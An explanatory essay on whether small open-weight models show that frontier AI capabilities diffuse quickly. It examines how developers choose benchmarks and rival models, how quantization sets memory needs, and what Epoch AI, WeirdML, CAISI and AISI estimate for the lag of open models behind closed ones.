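# Do 7B open models show that frontier AI capabilities spread quickly? The evidence, and how to judge small-model evaluations

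## The claim about 7B models and the terms needed to test it

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download and run. Since 2023, developers have released many open-weight models with about seven billion parameters ("7B"), the numbers a model learns in training. These models are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The best closed models are available only through their developers' services, and outside estimates put them at a trillion parameters or more. Developers often announce that a new small model equals one many times its size. Some readers infer that models running on anyone's computer will soon be able to do whatever the best closed models can do today.

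A typical announcement came in the first week of March 2026, when Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen3.5-9B. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's small open source Qwen3.5-9B beats OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B* reported that the new model outperforms an OpenAI model "13.5x larger" on tests that include graduate-level science and multilingual knowledge, and quoted users who run it on laptops. The same week an investor drew the wider conclusion. The 9B model matches Claude Opus 4.1, a closed model from Anthropic, and needs 12 GB of memory, wrote Tunguz (2026), in *Data Center Intelligence at the Price of a Laptop*, who summed up the change as "Three months from data center to laptop." A month later Tunguz (2026), in *Pocket Power*, extended the argument to phones, which at the current rate would run today's frontier models before their owners replace them. (The frontier is the best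 performance of any released model at a given date.)

Such announcements have kept coming. On 4 December 2026, ITHome's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* reported that a Qwen model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time rivals a model in the hundred-billion-parameter range on some abilities.

### The argument in four premises

To get from a table of scores to a forecast about phones, one has to accept four things:

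1. The small model matches the large one on the quoted tests.
2. Those tests stand for capability in general.
3. The interval between the two releases was short.
4. Future capabilities will reach small models at the same pace.

The match on the quoted tests is the easiest to check. Qwen's own table lists the 9B model at 81.7% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 80.1%. A rerun of both models under identical settings by someone with no stake in the result would be better evidence.

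It is harder to establish that these tests measure general capability. The 9B model does not match on every test Qwen chose to report: it scored far lower on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench v6, at 65.6 against 82.7. VentureBeat warned that models of this size can struggle to modify complex existing code, and that a small early mistake can derail a task with many steps. In an August 2025 study of consumer hardware, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cautioned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Scores on new or unpublished questions and trials on ordinary work can help show whether the benchmark results reflect general capability.

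Measuring the interval requires the release date of the first frontier model that reached the small model's level. Tunguz dates Claude Opus 4.1 to December 2025, but Epoch AI lists its release as 5 August 2025, which lengthens his three-month interval to seven months. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b doesn't measure the interval to the frontier, because that model is itself open-weight and trailed the best closed models from the start. For example, xAI's Grok 4 had scored 87% on GPQA Diamond a month before OpenAI released the gpt-oss family.

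To support the premise about pace, Tunguz says that GPT-4o's performance needed 1.8 trillion parameters and, 23 months later, fits in 4 billion, a 450-fold compression. Epoch AI lists 1.8 trillion parameters for the original GPT-4 and no figure for GPT-4o, so the ratio seems to pair one model's size with another's score. His chart also tracks only one benchmark, HumanEval, which consists of short programming exercises. Better evidence would be a lag that held steady over several generations of models and across different kinds of task. It would also help to know whether methods for shrinking models, such as distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), work as well for newer capabilities as for short programs.

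Some of these premises matter more than others. If the interval was seven months instead of three, the forecast date moves later by some months or years. But if the tests do not measure general capability, then what spread was skill at those tests, and the date hardly matters.

### Parameters, compression and memory

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. To produce each token, the computer runs the text so far through the model's parameters, or weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a 7B model takes up 14 GB.

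Quantization reduces this by rounding every weight to one of a small set of values. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values and take half a byte. Epoch AI uses a slightly higher average of 0.54 bytes per parameter, since a compressed file also has to hold the scaling factors that turn the rounded values back into usable numbers. For a 7B model:

7 billion × 0.54 bytes ≈ 3.8 GB

That covers the weights alone. Epoch AI's full sum is

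memory = weights + KV cache + runtime overhead

where the KV cache holds intermediate results for the text so far. Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB for a cache of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for overhead (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). On those assumptions a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, Nvidia's RTX 4090, can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and the 32 GB RTX 5090 one of about 40 billion. The cache grows with the text. At 20,000 tokens, an output length that some reasoning models reach on average, Epoch AI's allowance rises to 15 GiB. A 7B model normally needs a smaller cache, because it has fewer or narrower layers, but 3.8 GB is still a floor.

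This arithmetic probably explains why 7B became a standard size. Without compression, a 7B model fits on a 24 GB card, and at 4 bits it fits on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Meta made 7B the smallest size in its first LLaMA family in early 2023, and Mistral, Google and others followed with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. But "runs on a laptop" can also describe much larger models. In *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*, Willison (2024) ran a 70B model on a laptop with 64 GB of memory.

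Stronger compression further weakens the link between a model's size and the memory it needs. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, a vendor's announcement of November 2026, describes a 27B model that fits in 5.9 GB, or about 0.22 bytes per parameter. An 11B model needs roughly the same space at 4 bits. Epoch AI notes that more extreme quantization tends to reduce output quality, so a score that a developer measured on the uncompressed model may not hold for the compressed copy on a user's laptop.

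### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses all its weights to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Active parameters are those used to process one token, and they largely determine how much computation that takes. Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, because the router may pick different experts for the next token, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory.

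Qwen's December 2026 release shows how much the counts can differ. The name Qwen4-35B-A3B indicates 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active. Menow's *Qwen4 tourne en local* puts the active count at 3.8 billion and adds about 20.5 billion parameters that encode sequences of text, for a total near 56 billion. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model shows 57 billion. Menow calculates that the 4-bit files total about 33 GB, which is more than an RTX 5090 can hold. If a quantized version runs on a single graphics card, as ITHome reports, it must need a larger card, heavier compression, or part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory.

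Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a mixture-of-experts model performs better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, but worse than a dense model with the same total number. Neither count alone is therefore enough to tell which of two models with different designs is better.

"Small" here refers to total parameters, and a 7B-class model has roughly 7 to 9 billion. Qwen3.5-9B is at the upper edge, with 9.7 billion according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B*. It is a dense model. Qwen's specification lists ordinary feed-forward layers and no experts, although VentureBeat described the small models as activating only part of the network at a time. Because gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model, the factor of 13.5 in the headline comparison describes the difference in storage rather than in work per token.

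### Benchmarks, scores and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. The harness is the software, prompts and settings used to run the test. It sets, for example, how many worked examples the model sees first, how long it can reason before answering, and how many attempts are averaged.

These choices can change a score by more than the differences between models that make headlines. Qwen's table gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI, which takes most of its scores for small models from the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the same model at 62%. A different allowance for reasoning could explain the 9.5-point gap, which is about six times the 9B model's lead over gpt-oss-120b on that test. Public collections of scores also often mix harnesses. For GSM8K,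 a set of school mathematics problems, the 2026 analysis *How far behind are open models* traced about 70% of the scores to the developers' own reports, which used varying numbers of worked examples.

Four measures recur in the debate:

- GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.
- MMLU-Pro covers many academic and professional subjects, with up to ten answer options per question.
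- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one weighted score.

Epoch AI chose GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro because they test broad knowledge and reasoning, the best models took a fairly long time to approach full marks, and many models have scores on them. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index need more careful interpretation. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reports that agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58% of the index's weight, and considers it more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general capability. Artificial Analysis also revises the mix, so scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, GPT-5 has a score of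 69 in Epoch AI's 2025 data. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used version 4.1 and recorded a score of 60 in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5, a much newer model and the leader at the time.

### Three questions about diffusion, and two lags

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first models that have it to models that many people can run. Its speed depends on whether one counts open models of any size, models that fit on one consumer graphics card, or 7B-class models, and evidence about one of these groups does not settle the question for the others. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 0.54 bytes each, its weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 47 RTX 5090 cards. Anyone may download such a model, but almost nobody can run it at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight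 models* gives headline lags of four months for the most capable open models and a year or less for models on consumer hardware. Neither figure is specific to 7B models, since the consumer-hardware estimate includes models of up to 40 billion parameters.

"Lag" also has two meanings. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was where a given open model is today, and the forward-looking lag is how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. If the frontier and open models each improve at a constant rate, the backward-looking lag is the frontier's lead divided by its yearly gain, and the forward-looking lag is the same lead divided by the open models' yearly gain. The two lags are therefore equal only when both groups improve at the same rate. For example, if the frontier leads by 10 points and gains 10 points a year while open models gain 5, the backward-looking lag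 is one year and the forward-looking lag is two years.

Epoch AI's data show how the two lags can differ. On 28 May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an 8B model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, that scored 61% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 62% at its high setting on 12 September 2024, so the backward-looking lag was about eight and a half months. By the day of DeepSeek's release, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had moved the frontier to 84%. Nobody could measure the forward-looking lag that day, and more than nine months later Qwen3.5-9B was still short of that mark, at 81.7% by its developer's own count. Tunguz switches between the two lags when he moves from laptops to phones. His three months are an estimate of the backward-looking lag, but his prediction that phones will run today's frontier models requires an estimate of the forward-looking one.

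## What developers' comparison tables show and leave out

The scores in a developer's comparison table are normally real, but the developer decides which ones to include. Medical case reports have a similar limit. A doctor may accurately describe one patient's recovery, but readers cannot tell from the report how many other patients took the same drug and stayed ill. The developer's most important choices are the benchmark, the comparator (the rival model), the settings, and how narrow a task to test. Even if no one falsifies anything, each choice can produce a selection effect, the bias that arises when readers see only the favourable results out of many.

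### Two chatbots and a memo

In March 2023 a group at Stanford University made Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA 7B further on 52,000 instructions with answers. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had written the answers and nearly all the instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) reports a total cost below $600. The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

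A near tie over 179 comparisons is weak evidence of equality, because sampling error alone would allow Alpaca's true win rate to lie anywhere between about 43% and 58%. The choice of task probably mattered more. The prompts asked for things like emails and social media posts, each in a single reply, and fluency counts for a lot in such tasks. Taori and colleagues showed that Alpaca could still get facts wrong, as when it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They also acknowledged that their evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. They compared Alpaca with the model that had written its training data, and did not run the same comparison against ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about three and a half months earlier.

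Vicuna followed on 30 March. LMSYS, a group from Berkeley and four other institutions, trained a 13B LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) gave a headline figure of "90%* ChatGPT Quality". The figure came from a test in which GPT-4 wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and then rated pairs of answers, scoring each answer out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

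That ratio is hard to interpret. When GPT-4 rated Vicuna beside LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot, LLaMA scored 513 points and Vicuna 694. The same calculation therefore gives LLaMA 74% of Vicuna's quality, even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's own total also varied from 638 to 704 depending on which model it was compared with, a wider range than the 55 points that separated it from ChatGPT. The results by question are more informative. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT on 55% of the questions and rated Vicuna equal or better on the other 45%. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of code and mathematics.

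Within weeks, a Google engineer cited these models to argue that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting competitive advantage over open models. Patel and Ahmad (2023) republished his leaked internal memo in May, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) identified him as Luke Sernau. He wrote that outsiders with $100 and 13 billion parameters were doing things that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, and that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT".

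Sernau's evidence included Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala, a 13B chatbot from Berkeley. He called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect" but kept the model on his list of milestones. He included Koala because people preferred it or had no preference in more than half of its comparisons with ChatGPT. This counts every tie in Koala's favor. Sernau also noted that ChatGPT held a slight edge, so people must also have preferred ChatGPT or had no preference in more than half of the comparisons.

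The $100 covers only the last stage of training. For Alpaca, that stage took three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. Meta had paid for the original training of LLaMA 7B, which LMSYS put at 82,000 GPU-hours, about 3,400 times as much. OpenAI had paid for the models whose answers Alpaca and Vicuna learned from. Cheap imitation therefore depended on expensive models that other companies had already, in one case by accident, made available.

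The memo long remained a topic of policy debate. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) called it central to the public discussion about competition in AI, but argued that barriers to entry are significant for the most advanced models, while competition behind the frontier is intense. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions, according to an interview that TechYes reposted. Comparisons of chat replies could not establish that the gap was closing, though Sernau may still have been right that it was. A controlled study from the same month as the leak found that imitation models picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its abilities.

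### The choice of rival and the choice of test

Mistral 7B, which the French start-up Mistral AI released in September 2023, came with better evidence. Mistral used standard benchmarks instead of a judge's preferences, and it ran its own model and Meta's through the same evaluation pipeline, so differences in testing setup could not explain the results. It reported that Mistral 7B beat Llama 2 13B on every benchmark it evaluated, and beat the 34B model from the first LLaMA family in reasoning, mathematics and code. Mistral used the older 34B model because Meta had not released a 34B version of Llama 2.

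Mistral 7B's comparison tables included no closed models. It scored about 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Half a year earlier, OpenAI had reported 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4. Mistral 7B's score was higher than that of an open model almost twice its size, but about 26 points below GPT-4's. The comparison with the open model would matter to someone choosing a model to download in 2023, but only the gap to GPT-4 is relevant to how fast frontier capabilities spread.

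Mistral also estimated how large a Llama 2 model would have to be to match its 7B model. It would have to be more than three times as large on tests of reasoning and comprehension, but only 1.9 times as large on tests of factual knowledge, probably because a small model can store fewer facts. So a claim that a small model "equals a model three times its size" may be true for only some kinds of tests.

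DeepSeek's 8B model of May 2025 is a clearer case of choosing the test. DeepSeek took an 8B base model from Qwen and trained it on reasoning that its own much larger R1 model had written out. In the model card it announced that the result matched Qwen3-235B, a model with about 29 times as many parameters, on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. The same card has results for both models on four other tests:

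| Test | DeepSeek 8B | Qwen3-235B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.0 | 85.7 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.3 | 81.5 | −5.2 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 61.5 | 62.5 | −1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61.1 | 71.1 | −10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60.5 | 66.5 | −6.0 |

The 8B model leads on one of the five tests, by a tenth of a problem in a 30-problem contest, and trails by 4.4 points on average. Anyone who read past the headline could see this in DeepSeek's model card. The card also shows that DeepSeek's extra training made the model much better at contest math but no better at science questions. It scored 10 points higher than Qwen's own 8B chat model on AIME 2024 and about one point lower on GPQA Diamond.

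### How often a weaker model wins

A developer with more tests to choose from can find a favourable one more easily, even if the small model is worse at everything. Suppose that a model is truly 4 points worse than its rival on each of 20 independent tests, and that each measured difference carries random noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. That much noise is realistic. If a model answers about 80% of 200 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of

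√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 2.8 points

and the difference between two such scores has one of √2 × 2.8 ≈ 4 points. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. (Because both models answer the same questions, the true figure is usually somewhat smaller.)

The weaker model wins a test when the noise favours it by more than 4 points, which is one standard deviation. If the noise follows a normal distribution:

- chance of winning a given test: P(Z > 1) ≈ 0.159
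- expected number of wins: 20 × 0.159 ≈ 3.2
- chance of at least one win: 1 − 0.841²⁰ ≈ 0.97

The model will therefore win about three tests, with a 97% chance of winning at least one and a 64% chance of winning three or more, enough for a small table. The average win would be about 2 points, so readers of that table would see the model slightly ahead of a rival that is really 4 points better. Publishing all 20 results would correct this, because the average measured difference would be close to −4 points, with a noise of only 0.9, and would clearly show that the model is weaker.

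With five tests instead of 20, the chance of at least one win is still 58%. DeepSeek's table shows one win and an average deficit of 4.4 points, which is about what this calculation predicts for a model that is modestly worse on every test. The win may still reflect more than chance, because DeepSeek trained its model on long mathematical reasoning, which may have made it truly equal on that contest.

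Results on real tests are also not independent. A model that is weak at mathematics tends to lose on all the mathematics tests. This correlation leaves the expected number of wins unchanged but lowers the chance of getting at least one. Developers can raise that chance by choosing training data that improve particular scores, or by testing many private variants on a public leaderboard and publishing only the best.

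However, noise is unlikely to hide a large deficit. If the smaller model's true deficit on every test were 12 points instead of 4, its chance of winning even one of 20 tests would fall below 3%. A 7B-class model that matches a far larger one on a standard benchmark is therefore rarely much worse at that benchmark. It may be somewhat worse, or it may be good at that test and poor at others.

### Settings: Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-4o

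The forecast about phones rests on Tunguz's claim that Gemma 4 E4B, a small model Google released in April 2026, matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. He named four benchmarks: MATH, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval. Google made no such comparison. Google DeepMind reports only one of these benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, in its model card, and compares E4B only with other Gemma models.

The claim holds up on GPQA Diamond, where E4B scores 58.6% and GPT-4o scores 53.6% or 49.9% in OpenAI's own runs, depending on the system prompt. But E4B used a mode that GPT-4o doesn't have. The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* labels E4B's score as a "Thinking" result, which means the model wrote out a chain of reasoning before it answered.

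Artificial Analysis tested E4B with thinking on and off, and the effect varied too much between tests for any single correction to put a thinking and a non-thinking model on equal terms. With thinking on, E4B scored 57.6% on GPQA Diamond and 24.4% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, according to Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E4B (Reasoning)* (2026). With thinking off, it scored 54.9% and 3.9%, according to Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E4B (Non-reasoning)*. Thinking therefore adds under 3 points on the science questions, where E4B would roughly match GPT-4o without it, but multiplies the programming score by about six. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, E4B scored slightly lower with thinking (3.7%) than without (4.7%).

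Even a confirmed match with GPT-4o on HumanEval, the test behind Tunguz's 450-fold compression, would be weak evidence of equal ability. GPT-4o scored 90.2% on it. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public table of the company's own test results, lists o3, a far stronger reasoning model from 2025, at 87.4%. On GPQA, o3 scored 82.8%, about 29 points above GPT-4o. HumanEval had become too easy to separate the two, so a small model that reaches 90% might be as good as GPT-4o, much better or considerably worse.

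The ratio also depends on which parameter count is used for the small model. The "4B" in E4B's name refers to 4.5 billion "effective" parameters. Google DeepMind gives the total as 8 billion, because the model also contains large tables that it uses only to look up values for each token. Using the total, the reduction from 1.8 trillion parameters is a factor of 225, half of what Tunguz calculated, and E4B belongs in the 7B class.

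The model does less well on tests that Tunguz did not cite. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 E4B* gives it 5 points on the current version of the company's index, where the median for open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters is 10. Many models in that range are several times larger, so a score below the median is not a bad result, but it does not suggest that the model broadly equals a former frontier system. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) had given it 19 points on an earlier version of the index, which used a different mix of tests.

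Google's product page and model card report different results for E4B. On τ²-bench, which tests a model as a customer service agent using software tools, the product page gives only the retail score, 57.5%, while the model card gives an average over three sets of tasks, 42.2%. Gemma 3 27B, an older and larger model in the same tables, scored 6.6% on retail and 16.2% on average. E4B's lead is therefore 51 points on one page and 26 on the other. The product page also labels a row of five scores MMMLU, a multilingual test, while the model card lists the same scores under MMLU-Pro, so one of the labels must be wrong. The model card leaves E4B's cell blank for Humanity's Last Exam. These differences don't change the finding that E4B is much better than earlier Gemma models of its size, but they show that a reported lead can vary widely even between the developer's own pages.

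### A narrow task and what it can establish

Fermisense's 9B specialist for catalogue review has the narrowest task. Its developer tested it on that one job, using 200 validation episodes, each a complete attempt at the task. No one has independently replicated the result. At an 80% success rate, 200 episodes give a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a lead of a few points over a rival could easily be noise.

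The word "validation" also matters, because developers commonly use a validation set to choose which version of a model to keep, and then measure that version on a separate test set. If Fermisense chose its final version by its results on these 200 episodes, the reported score is probably somewhat too high, for the same reason that the best of 20 test results is too high. An independent trial on new catalogue entries, with the larger rival given the same instructions and tools, would settle both points.

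The basic claim is still plausible. In e-commerce tasks such as classifying products and extracting names from listings, small models with specialised training often do as well as very large models that receive only a few examples in the prompt. A company that checks thousands of entries every day benefits from a cheap model that does this well, even if the model can't solve olympiad problems. For that company, a win on this narrow task is a better guide than a general index.

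Such a win on one task does not show that small models are catching up in general. The specialist's developer had to choose the task, obtain examples and define a correct review, and someone would have to repeat that work for each new task. If small models catch up mainly this way, frontier capabilities will spread one task at a time, starting with tasks that have good training examples and clear marking rules. A 9B model that is good at many unrelated tasks without such preparation would be stronger evidence of a general catch-up, so general models such as Qwen3.5-9B make better test cases than specialists.

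Developers can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that they cannot run every test. E4B generated 17.5 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index once, and the median for comparable models is 85.7 million. Testing a closed rival also means paying a competitor, and some benchmarks take days to set up. But a developer who can run only eight tests can still name them before seeing the results and then publish all eight, including the losses. Mistral used one pipeline for every model, which shows that a small company can also control the settings, at least when its rivals' models are open.

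## How many months the best open models trail

In recent measurements, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by two to ten months, with most estimates between four and seven. The estimates cover open models of any size, and nearly all of them measure the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now. Much of the variation comes from differences in how each group decides that an open model has caught up.

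### Epoch AI's four months

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that it estimates from results on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI:

1. took the open model with the highest ECI available by that day;
2. looked back through the models that had held the overall record, to find the last date on which the record holder was not significantly better than this open model;
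3. counted the days since that date.

The average over all the days was four months.

The result depends heavily on what "significantly better" means. ECI scores are uncertain because they rest on a limited number of benchmark results. Epoch AI estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping. It randomly draws a new set of results from the real set, with some results repeated and others left out, and recalculates every model's score. It does this many times, comparing the open model with a former record holder in each sample. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.

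Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, shows how much this rule matters. Its ECI is 151.6, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025. By the best estimates alone, Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so it was five months behind when it was released. But Kimi K2.6's uncertainty interval runs from 148 to 159, and Gemini 3 Pro leads it by less than 2 points. If Kimi K2.6 beat both Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in at least 5% of the samples, but beat Claude Opus 4.6 less often than that, the lag would be only two and a half months, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026.

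The 5% rule favors the open model, which can lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as level. The less certain its score, the easier it is to reach 5%. Epoch AI reports that the average lag rises from four months to six if the open model's best estimate must be strictly higher than the closed model's, which is roughly the same as requiring it to win half of the comparisons. Six months is therefore closer to a central estimate, and four months is the shortest lag that the data do not rule out.

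The gap in points supports the longer figure. Over the same period the best open model was on average 8 ECI points below the best model of any kind, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In a separate analysis Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace:

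8 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.57 years ≈ 7 months

The confidence interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to about six to nine months.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, had a headline figure of three months. The method note gives 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and an average gap of 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14. For that estimate, Epoch AI averaged over ECI scores instead of days, measuring how much later open models reached each score that both groups had reached since January 2023. The lag varied widely. Open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, and Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having done so with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

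The October interval easily includes four months, so these two estimates do not show that the gap grew. Both lack scores for some strong open models. In October 2025 Epoch AI had too few results for gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and noted that the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was. The May 2026 data have no ECI for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out that April. Epoch AI also says its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

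### Timing each score

The group that runs WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, published another study in May 2026. This is the study that traced most GSM8K scores to developers' own reports. The group measured delays separately on each of 17 benchmarks instead of combining them into an index. Nine of the benchmarks have public questions, and the other eight are wholly or partly private.

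On each benchmark, the group set a series of threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measured the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to pass several thresholds, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open model to pass some of them, on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. When the same two models set the lag for several thresholds on one benchmark, the group counted only one of those thresholds. This left about 110 data points.

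The group dated each delay by the open model's release, which avoids a bias in the recent figures. Many delays for the latest closed models have not ended, because open models have yet to catch up. If the delays were dated by the closed model's release, the recent figures would include only the short delays that had already ended, and the current gap would look too small.

By this method, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The public and private sets show nearly the same trend even though they share no benchmarks, which makes the trend more credible than either set alone would.

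The usual explanation for the difference between public and private tests is that open developers train more heavily on public test material, or on close imitations of it. But the private benchmarks also cover different subjects. The group's "reasoning" category had the largest gap, and all three of its benchmarks are private, so the data cannot separate the effect of secret questions from the effect of harder reasoning.

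The group was open about several weaknesses:

- **Lucky scores.** The first model to pass a threshold has often had a somewhat lucky run, a bias known as the winner's curse. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models have more chances to pass a threshold early, and the gap looks larger than it is.
- **Poor hosting.** To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside companies that promise not to store any data. Errors in those companies' setups can lower an open model's score without anyone noticing.
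- **Access to private questions.** OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a private set of research-level mathematics problems. Testers of closed models also have to send the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles through the developers' own services. Both could raise closed scores.
- **Missing models.** Few benchmarks have results for every important model. The group dropped a threshold when an untested model would probably have changed the delay a lot. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of these judgments, and the authors overruled it in some cases, always to keep a data point.

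The first three biases make the gap look larger than it is, and the second and third mainly affect private tests, so the true lag on those tests could be somewhat shorter than eight to ten months. But the group speculates that open models are even further behind in ordinary work, because the large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

### Government tests and cyber skills

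*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), avoids the hosting problem. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran them on its own servers. It also reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on two benchmarks to check that its setup worked.

CAISI then used 15 benchmarks to estimate the overall ability of each of 35 models. Its method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. By this measure, GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, so the lag was six months. On cyber tasks, which CAISI analysed separately, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of a little over four months.

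The individual results vary much more than these averages suggest. The table shows the percentages for GLM-5.2 and two closed models that were already on the market when CAISI published its report:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
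| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 matches Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics and science, but both models and GPT-5.5 score near full marks, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 behind GPT-5.5. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this test. PortBench being unpublished cannot fully explain GLM-5.2's weaker results, because GPT-5.5 also scores almost twice as high on ExploitBench, which is public. Both benchmarks use long, hard tasks with many steps.

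*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at four to seven months and also finds a difference between short and long tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering a program. A data analyst without security training could solve the easiest tasks, while the hardest are for specialists with ten years' experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

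In the long exercises, the model has to attack a simulated computer network from start to finish without help. One network has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier in cyber skills even at release. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan.

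AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, using largely different cyber tests, so the four-month figure for short tasks is fairly credible. AISI warned against assuming that the lag will stay the same. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2's results don't show when an open model will match them.

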